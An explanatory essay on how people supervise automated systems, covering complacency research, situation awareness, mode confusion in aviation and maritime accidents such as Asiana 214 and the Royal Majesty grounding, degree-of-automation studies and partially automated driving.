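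The habit persisted in part even when the automation failed completely. When the experimenters switched off the automatic correction for the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the constant-reliability group caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable-reliability group.

### Rarer failures and other tests

Even the better system in that experiment failed about 12 times an hour, far more often than an airline would accept. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested 36 students with automation that failed only once in 30 minutes. In the group that had several tasks, 58% detected the failure, compared with 83% during practice, when they watched the gauges without automation.

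This is closer to real supervision, but each person provides little evidence because one failure gives only one hit or one miss. Both percentages would fit a group of 12 in which seven people detected the failure under automation and ten in practice, a difference of three people. The study supports the 1993 result mainly because it found a difference in the same direction.

Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had found no such effect in 1989. Their participants monitored a simulated air traffic control display, either unaided or with a computer that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. The computer failed once early in the session and once late. People who had relied on it were about as good at finding the conflicts as people who had worked without it. These participants had only the one task, and the 1993 experiment also found good detection in that condition, so the two results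 are compatible. When there is nothing else to do, a look costs little. (A person with a single task can still decline over a long watch, for the reasons that vigilance researchers dispute.)

In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment and again found that people detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove it, but that leaves open whether more deliberate training helps.

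The effect of reliability is less settled. May and colleagues found in 1993 that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In another experiment, people used alarm systems that caught between 69% and 94% of faults, and all of them did better than a group without an alarm. Those with the worst alarm put more effort into checking the gauges themselves and did worse on a second task. People can evidently adapt to a poor machine, though the participants in the 1993 experiment mostly did not.

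*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people each supervised three automated displays at once. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and an eye tracker recorded where people looked. Participants looked at the three displays about equally often, although the square-root formula would give the least reliable display about 2.4 times as many looks as the most reliable if delays were equally harmful on all three. They detected failures almost equally well on each display, but detected fewer when their workload was high, as in the earlier work.

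These people were not simply complacent, because they gave the reliable display a larger share of their looks than the formula's ideal, and the unreliable one a smaller share. They may not have worked out how reliable each display was, or they may have preferred to check all three in a regular rotation because it was easier to keep up.

### Looking without seeing

The formulas assume that a person who looks at a failed machine will notice the failure, but people can look at a display and take in nothing from it. The 2019 experiment hints at how much noticing a failure depends on what there is to see. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives the person an alert to check, whereas a miss requires them to find the fault without one.

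Parasuraman and Manzey discuss eye-tracking evidence of people who looked at the relevant information and still missed the failure. They treat complacency as a matter of attention, and people can look at a machine without paying attention to it. If so, counting glances overestimates how much people check. Operators who are required to look at a panel every minute may do so without checking it, just as Bainbridge warned that people can copy numbers into a log without taking them in.

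Airline pilots seem to direct their attention more deliberately, to where it matters most. *Vigilance impossible* observed pilots during routine monitoring in the cockpit and found no decline in their monitoring over long watches. Other tasks kept interrupting the pilots, and misses followed. When nothing interrupted them, the pilots reported a great deal of mind wandering. They often saved it for moments when their monitoring would not obviously suffer, but when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

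Incident reports also suggest that other tasks draw people away from monitoring. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, describes Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972 after slowly losing height while its crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear light. Incident reports depend on what people chose to write down, and pilots may find it easier to admit that they were busy than that they trusted the machine too much.

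### Whether complacency explains anything

NASA's reporting system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition describes a blameworthy attitude, but the experiments measure how many failures people detect.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone cannot show complacency. Even a person who samples a display at the best possible rate will miss some signals, because they must sometimes look elsewhere. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to know the optimal rate and show that the person looked less often than that. Moray and Inagaki called the opposite error, looking more often than the optimum, scepticism. They also objected to the moral judgement in the word "complacent", writing that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame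 the operator" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance).

The operator who looked every 300 seconds and caught 3% of failures shows that this reasoning is sound. It applies directly to the 1993 experiment, whose designers did not calculate an optimum or record participants' looks. They had also told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, so someone who neglected the gauges might have been following instructions.

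People with variable automation caught more than twice as many of the failures as people with constant-reliability automation, with no measurable loss on tracking or fuel management. Even if we don't know the optimal amount of monitoring, this suggests that the constant-reliability group did too little, unless checking more had drawbacks that the study didn't measure. Participants who checked more may have worked harder or found the sessions more tiring, and their scores on the other tasks would not necessarily show it.

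To calculate an optimum, a researcher has to decide whose losses to count. In the formula, k is the loss from taking a look and L the loss from delay. Outside the laboratory, the operator bears the first, in effort and in other work left undone, while passengers or patients may bear the second. An operator can therefore look exactly as often as is best for the operator and still look less often than the public would want. If an employer adds a second task and punishes people for doing it late, k rises, and operators can be expected to look less often.

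Sidney Dekker made a broader criticism in papers with David Woods in 2002 and Erik Hollnagel in 2004. They called complacency and several related concepts folk models, meaning everyday labels that sound scientific but explain little. Suppose an investigator is told that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, and that complacency means overconfidence or excessive trust. This replaces one label with another without describing how the pilot's attention moved from one thing to the next. The critics also argued that such concepts cannot be proved wrong, because if the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, complacency will be found after every missed warning.

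Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments that had measured each concept through behaviour, physiological signals or questionnaires. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance, so a person can have a poor grasp of a situation and still do well by luck. This answers the charge of circularity if researchers measure the concepts separately from performance.

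Indramani Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency. Its items cover attitudes to everyday machines, for instance whether people save time by using a cash machine. Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students in 2001 and found that those with high scores did worse at supervising an automated system. But the high scorers also did worse at a tracking task they performed by hand, and scores on the questionnaire correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on another about everyday slips, such as failing to notice road signs. High scorers may therefore be inattentive in general, whether or not they trust machines.

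The folk-model objection is therefore strongest against accident reports that offer complacency as a cause. It is weaker against the experiments, which yield predictions that could have failed. The 1993 study would have counted against the idea if people had done equally well with constant and variable automation, and the Thackray and Touchstone result led researchers to narrow their claim to people with competing tasks. The experiments show that busy people miss many of the failures of automation that behaves consistently. They give much less support to the idea that a smug state of mind causes this behaviour.

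In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by how people allocate their attention, and attribute it to a combination of the person, the situation and the automation. They regard automation bias, which includes following a machine's wrong advice, as an overlapping result of the same process. An investigator who took this approach would ask how often the operator looked, what else the job required at that moment, and how long the failure stayed visible. The investigator could then estimate whether anyone in that position would have caught the failure.

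## Losing track of what the machine is doing

An operator can look at the right display at the right moment and still not know what is happening. A reading helps only someone who knows what produced it, whether it is normal in the circumstances and where it is heading. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, and many use a definition by Mica Endsley that divides it into three levels:

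1. Perception: noticing the relevant facts, such as an aircraft's speed.
2. Comprehension: understanding what the facts mean together, for instance that the speed is falling because the engines are idling.
3. Projection: working out what will happen next, for instance that the aircraft will soon be too slow to land safely.

An eye tracker shows where a person looked, but not whether they reached even the first level of situation awareness. To measure all three levels, Endsley stopped simulations at unpredictable moments, blanked the displays, and asked participants what was happening and what would happen next. The answers measure awareness separately from performance, but they also depend on memory, and a pilot who knows exactly where to find a number may not remember it.

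Dekker and Woods's objection to complacency as an explanation applies here too. Saying after an accident that a crew "lost situation awareness" explains little unless the investigator can also say which fact the crew lacked and why.

### Watching and doing

A person watching an autopilot is in much the same position as a passenger on a boat that someone else is steering by hand. The helmsman knows how far they have turned the wheel and sees how fast the bow swings. If the rudder is damaged and the same turn swings the bow half as fast, they can tell that something has changed. The passenger sees only the bow, so they can't tell whether a slow swing means a damaged rudder or a helmsman who wanted a gentle turn.

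Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether people detect changes in a system better when they control it than when they monitor it. Eighteen people worked with a pursuit display, on which a marker has to follow a moving target. They either controlled the marker or monitored the system, and the system's response to control occasionally changed. People detected these changes faster and more accurately when they were in control.

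In an earlier experiment with 16 people, described in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens suddenly changed the order of control. At a low order, holding a stick to one side might move the marker at a steady speed, while at a higher order the same action makes it accelerate. They wanted to separate what people learn by eye from what they learn by proprioception, the sense of position and force in one's own limbs. The "internal model" is a person's expectation of how the system will respond.

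The controllers could easily have done worse at detecting changes, because they also had to steer. By adjusting to a changed system, they might have corrected the errors that would have revealed the change.

The 1982 experiment also showed that practice at controlling made people better monitors, but practice at monitoring did not make them better at detecting changes while in control. Monitors who had controlled the system relied on different perceptual cues than monitors who had not. This supports Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run a plant by hand, because monitoring alone may not teach them what to look for.

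The experiment was small, though, and used a kind of fault that is easier to detect when steering by hand. Steering an aircraft by hand would not help a pilot notice a wrong entry in the flight plan. Manual control also takes up attention that a busy pilot may need elsewhere.

### Faults that the autopilot corrects

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can hide a developing fault. This happened two years later on a China Airlines Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles. The aircraft was at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and about a minute and a half later the engine stopped producing thrust.

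An aircraft with less thrust on its right side turns and rolls to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, which this autopilot did not use. It could correct only by turning the control wheel to the left, by at most about 23 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight recorder to reconstruct what followed.

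| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43, the autopilot went from using less than a third of its available correction to using all of it, while the bank changed by about one degree. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The captain's instruments were accurate, but apart from the falling airspeed they looked almost normal. Only the position of the control wheel showed how close the autopilot was to its limit. The captain did not normally check the wheel when scanning his instruments, and his hands were not on it.

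He knew that the engine had failed, but not how much correction the autopilot was applying to keep the aircraft level. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster and stop the loss of speed. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where he could not tell which way up it was. He regained full control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

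The NTSB thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the corrections himself. His training manual recommended trimming the rudder and disengaging the autopilot after an engine failure.

Hidden compensation explains only part of the accident. From 10:13:58, the aircraft was visibly banking to the right, and the captain had 52 seconds to notice before he disconnected the autopilot. The attitude indicator, which shows bank, was beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the engine fault and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but found that the evidence did not support it. The compensation had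 hidden the problem while it was easy to correct, so he had to discover a steep bank while he was busy with something else.

### Modes that change unnoticed

Many machines respond differently to the same action depending on their mode. A person who types a password with caps lock on, for example, presses the keys that would have been right with it off. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that this kind of mistake requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in each mode.

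Mode awareness means knowing which mode a machine is in and what it will do in that mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what comes next. These difficulties correspond closely to Endsley's three levels, applied to the machine instead of the outside world.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of what the flight management system, the computer they program to guide the aircraft, is doing. Their NASA report (1993) brings together three papers on the system. For one, they collected pilots' experience of using it in service, and for another they ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of what it was doing. Pilots could handle routine tasks but did not fully understand how the system's modes fitted together.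 These gaps mattered most when something unusual happened.

Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, trace the problem to flexibility. Each added mode gives pilots another way to do the job, but they must also learn how it works, decide when to use it and keep track of whether it is active. A designer who adds modes without helping pilots with this extra work creates new opportunities for error. Pilots call the result a surprise, and Immanuel Barshi finds "automation surprises" in aviation research from the late 1980s to 2024.

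The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 shows how such a surprise can develop. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good visibility, but it was too high. It had an autopilot to control its path and an autothrottle to control engine thrust. NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* give this sequence:

1. The pilot flying selected "flight level change" to descend faster, and the autothrottle went from its speed mode to its thrust mode. But the crew had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb.
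2. To stop the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed.
3. He lowered the nose to descend faster. The engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft slowed down.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's work on flight operations in the accident, reports that all three expected the autothrottle to engage and maintain the speed. It did neither, though it was working as designed. Cox explains that on older aircraft a pilot had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly, and HOLD removed that step.

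At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly right for landing. A glance at the number would have reassured a pilot, but it was falling quickly and the engines were still at idle. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. At about 200 feet the crew realized they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to recover. It hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

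The crew might not have understood the word HOLD even if they had seen it. FlightGlobal quotes Robert Sumwalt of the NTSB as saying that a test pilot from the US aviation regulator had not understood the same feature on a similar aircraft. The head of training at a large operator of 777s doubted that pilots widely knew that the autothrottle would not "wake up" in this situation. In a 2023 Informa Markets column, a writer who had taken part in the investigation recalls asking a 777 captain about it four years after the crash and getting the wrong answer. This is only an anecdote, but the other reports suggest that the misunderstanding went well beyond this crew.

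Parts of the automation were also connected in ways that were easy to miss. A flight director displays guidance for the pilot to follow, and each of the two pilots had one. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, switching both off together, as the airline's procedures required, would have reset the autothrottle and cleared the pending hold. So whether the autothrottle controlled the speed could depend on how the pilots switched off a different device.

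Responsibility for the accident was disputed. KQED reports that Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain a safe speed after HOLD. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed first among the causes. Its contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. This order is reasonable because the airspeed indicator was correct throughout and any of the pilots could have read it. But they believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, which gave them a reason to check other things first.

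### A bad input that looks like a good one

In June 1995, a loose cable caused the automation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to change mode. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to NTSB (1997), its GPS antenna cable separated enough to cut off the satellite signal about 52 minutes after the ship left port.

The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. The estimate leaves out wind and current, so its error can grow over time. A short, quiet alarm sounded and the small letters "DR" appeared on the screen, but latitude and longitude were still displayed in larger figures. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect this.

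The autopilot went on steering to keep the displayed position on the planned route. The ship's true position was

true position = displayed position + drift

so with the displayed position held on the route, the whole of the drift became the distance by which the ship was off course. The display showed almost no error, because the autopilot was correcting the estimated position and not the real one. An officer who checked the display against the planned route would have found excellent agreement every time. The agreement proved nothing, because the autopilot and the display relied on the same bad data.

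The *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. According to NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. The voyage had lasted well over a day, so the error had grown by less than a mile an hour on average, too slowly to cause a sudden change that someone might have noticed. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

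The officers had independent evidence. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* describes a lookout who reported "blue and white water dead ahead", a sign of shallow water, and a second officer who acknowledged the report but did nothing. Data from Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, later confirmed the ship's true position. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* adds that nobody had reset the depth alarm from zero to three metres when the ship left Bermuda. Set to three metres, it would have sounded over shoals the ship crossed on the way.

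In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) letter to the cruise line, the NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. The board also criticised international standards for designing and testing such systems. Both findings fit the facts, since the officers ignored evidence they had, and the equipment displayed an estimate in almost the same form as a measurement.

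### Norman's argument for better feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the fault in cases like these lay in poor feedback to the crews, not in too much automation. Automation was powerful enough to take over the work but not to handle every abnormal situation, and it did not keep people informed as a human colleague would. Norman thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

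He asked readers to imagine a captain handing control either to an autopilot or to the first officer. In both cases, someone or something else is flying. But if an engine slowly lost power, the first officer would probably remark that the aircraft needed more and more correction, while the autopilot would apply the same correction without comment.

Norman supported this with an incident from 1987. An airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot had turned the control wheel to balance the weight. Nobody noticed the wheel until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading, without understanding what it meant. The remark prompted the captain to look around the cockpit, see that the wheel was off centre, and have the first officer disconnect the autopilot to check.

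Norman argues that making information available is not enough to provide adequate feedback. He took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer again missed the wheel's position, even though the engineer had read the report of the original incident.

Norman also described a 1979 commuter aircraft crash to show that the problem can occur without automation. The captain had become incapacitated, but the first officer did not realise it because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases support Norman's claim that silence is dangerous whoever is flying. They also weaken his comparison, because they show that a human colleague does not always provide the feedback he expected. The comparison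 was a thought experiment that he had not yet tested but planned to.

Better feedback would have helped most with hidden compensation. On the China Airlines flight, an alert set at half of the autopilot's available correction would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. He might still have missed the alert while watching the airspeed, but it would have drawn attention to how much the autopilot was correcting, which his instruments did not show.

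Norman accepted that any competent programmer could write an alert for a known problem like this. But the next fault might involve a different system, and nobody knew how to build automation that could detect unexpected trends in general and alert the crew at the right moment. Adding a separate alarm for every possibility would give the crew too many warnings. He also recognised that designers often left feedback out because the automation works without it, so it seems unnecessary until something fails.

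A degraded input is almost as easy to address if the equipment can detect it. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* had already marked its data as invalid, so it would have been simple to add a loud alarm that continued until an officer responded. Such an alarm cannot warn of an error that the receiver does not detect. Catching those errors requires comparing the receiver's data with a separate source, such as by sounding an alarm when GPS and Loran-C disagree by more than a mile.

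How much a better display reduces mode confusion depends on what the person already understands. Replacing HOLD with a plain statement that the autothrottle was not controlling speed would have helped the Asiana crew more than a brighter HOLD. But no message can make up for every gap in a pilot's knowledge of a system with many interacting modes, and a designer may do better to remove some modes or change how they behave. Asiana proposed changing the autothrottle's behavior so that it would restore a safe speed by itself, which would have made the crew's misunderstanding much less dangerous.

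Feedback helps least with the disadvantage of passive watching. A display could show the person monitoring an autopilot its inputs as well as their effects, which is part of what the passenger on the boat lacks. But that person still would not feel the controls, and might not gain the knowledge that people in Kessel and Wickens's experiment acquired by controlling the system first and kept when they went back to watching.

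## Whether partial automation is the hardest to monitor

Many people who study automated cars think that partial automation is the hardest to monitor, because the machine does almost everything but a person must still catch its failures. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) makes a common argument that the better an automated system performs, the more complacent its supervisor becomes, so carmakers might do better to return some of the driving to people until the technology can work without them.

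This argument combines two claims. The first is that awareness, and with it the ability to recover from a failure, falls steadily as the machine does more. The second is that things are worst at some middle level of automation and improve beyond it. The second claim is hard to believe of awareness itself, since we wouldn't expect a passenger asleep in a driverless taxi to know more about the traffic than a driver supervising a Level 2 car.

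But missed failures can peak in the middle even if awareness falls all the way up the scale, because their number also depends on how often the machine needs help:

missed failures = failures that need a person × share of them that the person misses

The figures below are invented, and cover 1,000 hours of driving.

| What the machine does | Failures that need a person | Share missed | Missed failures |
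|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of hazards while the person drives | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Drives while the person watches | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Drives and handles nearly all failures itself | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The person in the last row is the worst monitor of the three, but the machine rarely needs monitoring. So evidence that the middle of the scale is the most dangerous part doesn't show that people are least aware there.

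### Keeping some of the decisions

Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), compared several degrees of automation in one experiment. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that works out recommendations from stored knowledge. There were five levels:

1. The person decided without help.
2. The system recommended a decision and the person made it.
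3. The system decided, but acted only if the person agreed.
4. The system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The system decided and acted alone.

When the expert system then failed and participants had to make the decisions themselves, those with low situation awareness were also slow to decide. People kept more of their awareness at the intermediate levels than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss of awareness most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to work out what the information means for the choice, but can read the same information without doing so when the system has already decided.

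The claim that the middle is worst can still be true even though the middle did better than the top in this experiment. Unlike a car at SAE Level 5, the experiment's "full automation" still relied on a person to take over when the system failed. That person's role was closer to that of a driver in a Level 2 car, who has nothing to do until something goes wrong. At the three levels that did better, the person had at least some say in each decision.

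*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from a flight experiment. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. In the partial condition, a computer located and identified targets, but the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a later study by Endsley and David Kaber, people doing a dynamic control task recovered less well from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions. But their awareness was higher when the machine selected among the options, whereas passive processing should have lowered it. One possible explanation is that the machine's selecting gave people more time to look around, which improves awareness as long as they use the time that way.

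In the same experiment, performance was worse when the person and the machine generated the options jointly than when either did it alone, a rare case of a middle arrangement being worse than those on both sides of it. But this happened in ordinary operation, and it had more to do with the difficulty of working with the machine than with the difficulty of monitoring it.

### What 18 studies show together

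Individual experiments on this subject are small and use different tasks, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They found that more automation improves results while the automation works and makes them worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

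Few of the original studies reported how large their effects were. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation, ranked them again by outcome, and measured how well the two orders agreed. They treated conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Leaving ties aside, the measure they used, Kendall's tau, is

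τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if the outcome falls with every step, and around zero if there is no consistent direction.

| Outcome | Studies | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
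| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Awareness and recovery tended to fall as automation rose, but not in every study. Of the 11 studies that measured awareness, five found a decline, four found no effect, and two found an improvement. The averages also don't measure how much worse people became, because a one-second delay and a one-minute delay count equally if both are statistically significant.

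The averages don't rule out recovery being worst at a middle degree of automation, either. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people recover best at the lowest, worst at the middle and moderately well at the highest. As automation increases, recovery gets worse in two of the three pairs and better in one, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33, which is almost exactly the average for recovery. To find a dip, a researcher has to look at the order of the results within each experiment.

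The meta-analysis gives the 1995 navigation experiment a τ of −0.84 for both awareness and recovery. With five levels of automation and the usual correction for ties, that value arises only if three levels tied and no higher level did better than a lower one. Both measures therefore declined as automation increased, with a flat stretch but no dip at the intermediate levels.

Onnasch and her colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the whole set of studies. They doubted the popular advice that medium automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when the automation failed, and they found no level below which the benefits came without that risk.

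Onnasch and her colleagues did find that the risk appeared to jump between automation that gathers and analyses information and automation that selects or carries out an action. A medical program that combines symptoms into a diagnosis is on one side of this boundary, and one that recommends a treatment is on the other. In the six studies that compared systems on both sides, the average for performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They proposed that choosing an action helps a person remember and understand the situation, so a person who no longer chooses is less prepared to take over.

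That boundary has become one of the most useful ideas in the field, but it rests on little evidence. Only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, with values of −0.82 and −1. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the data, and they tested several other possible influences that turned out not to matter. The pattern in the two experiments is clear enough to justify running more, but it is weak grounds for redesigning a control room.

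### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most participants in the 18 studies were students working on simplified tasks. Licensed operators, who know their plant and work in crews, might not lose track of what it is doing so easily. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised system that did varying amounts of the work, starting from none.

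Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the reverse of the lumberjack prediction. They did not find the expected drop in workload or the expected harm to performance when something failed. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The fault was in a valve of the plant's pressure relief system. The computerised procedures kept working, so the automation whose degree varied never failed.
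- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant parameters were important. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Only eight crews took part, which may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between good times and bad.

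The objection about the valve is strong. Both sides can accept that a support system that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. But operators of real plants often face this situation, in which the automation works as designed while something it depends on goes wrong. If the lumberjack effect does not cover such cases, it applies to less of an operator's work than its name suggests.

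With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a real harm from high automation. A crude test would count how many crews did worse with high automation than with low. If automation made no difference, seven or more crews would differ in the same direction about 7% of the time, so only a unanimous result would pass the usual 5% threshold. If high automation made four crews in five do worse, all eight would do worse with a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. An analysis that uses the size of each difference would be more likely to detect the harm.

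The improvement in awareness was significant, so the small sample does not explain it. But the crews answered the questionnaire after each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened. Their answers may therefore not reflect how well they understood the fault when it began.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points and kept their sceptical conclusion. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they had also argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can deduce how people will perform in a complex system from data on simple ones. Taken strictly, that argument would also prevent anyone from applying their nuclear result to an aircraft or a car.

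Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the lumberjack effect extends to real work. The crews in the simulator were also working through a procedure step by step, without a separate task competing for their attention, unlike a driver using a telephone. In the laboratory, people with nothing else to do monitor automation fairly well, so even a supporter of the effect might expect it to be weak in the simulator.

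### Partly automated cars

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared supervising a Level 2 system with driving by hand. Nineteen were on real roads and 22 in simulators.

Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do something else, such as use a phone, when the system was on. Their mental workload did not change significantly, which is surprising if supervising is less work than driving. The individual studies disagreed. Some found that workload fell, and one found that it rose and attributed this to the strain of supervising the system for a long time. Drivers may also keep their workload steady by filling the freed time with other tasks. Average workload would then not show the more important change in what they are doing.

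These studies compare only two levels of automation, so they cannot show that Level 2 is worse than higher levels. Vasta and Biondi left out Level 3, partly because they could find only one on-road experiment that compared it with manual driving. The claim that partial automation is the hardest to monitor is therefore mostly untested for cars.

Short experiments also miss what happens once a system becomes familiar. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and his colleagues reported a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty volunteers each drove a test car for about a month, and ten of them had a Volvo with a Level 2 system. The researchers used video to record signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone.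 Drivers using the Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show such signs after a month as at the beginning. Once they were used to it, they were also about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

Ten drivers is a small sample, and hand position is an imperfect measure of attention, since a person can watch the road with both hands in their lap. But the change is in the direction one would expect if people check a machine less as it keeps working. It also means that even a careful test of new users is likely to find them more attentive than they will be a month later.

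Looking at the road is not enough either. The Irish Times describes a test-track study in which Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo Cars, used alerts to keep employees' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The alerts worked, and researchers measuring only glances would have judged the drivers attentive, yet almost 30% of them let the car run straight into an object. Interviewed afterwards, these drivers said they had seen it coming but trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object but failed at projection, because they were wrong about what the car would do next.

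### Crashes and the regulators

Crash records show the same failure outside the test track. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It had identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Many of the drivers braked or steered very late or not at all. Five seconds is long enough for someone watching the road to brake, so lack of time does not explain most of these crashes.

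The regulator's more recent cases involve different failures. In January 2025 it extended an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, after two fatal night-time collisions with stationary cars. At motorway speeds the system was designed not to react to stationary objects that it detected far ahead, because many such detections are false. A driver who had seen the car brake for moving traffic many times would have had little reason to expect this. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced system, which also needs supervision, had driven through red lights and into the wrong lanes. An investigation is not a finding of fault. But when a car suddenly runs a red light, the supervisor has far less than five seconds to react.

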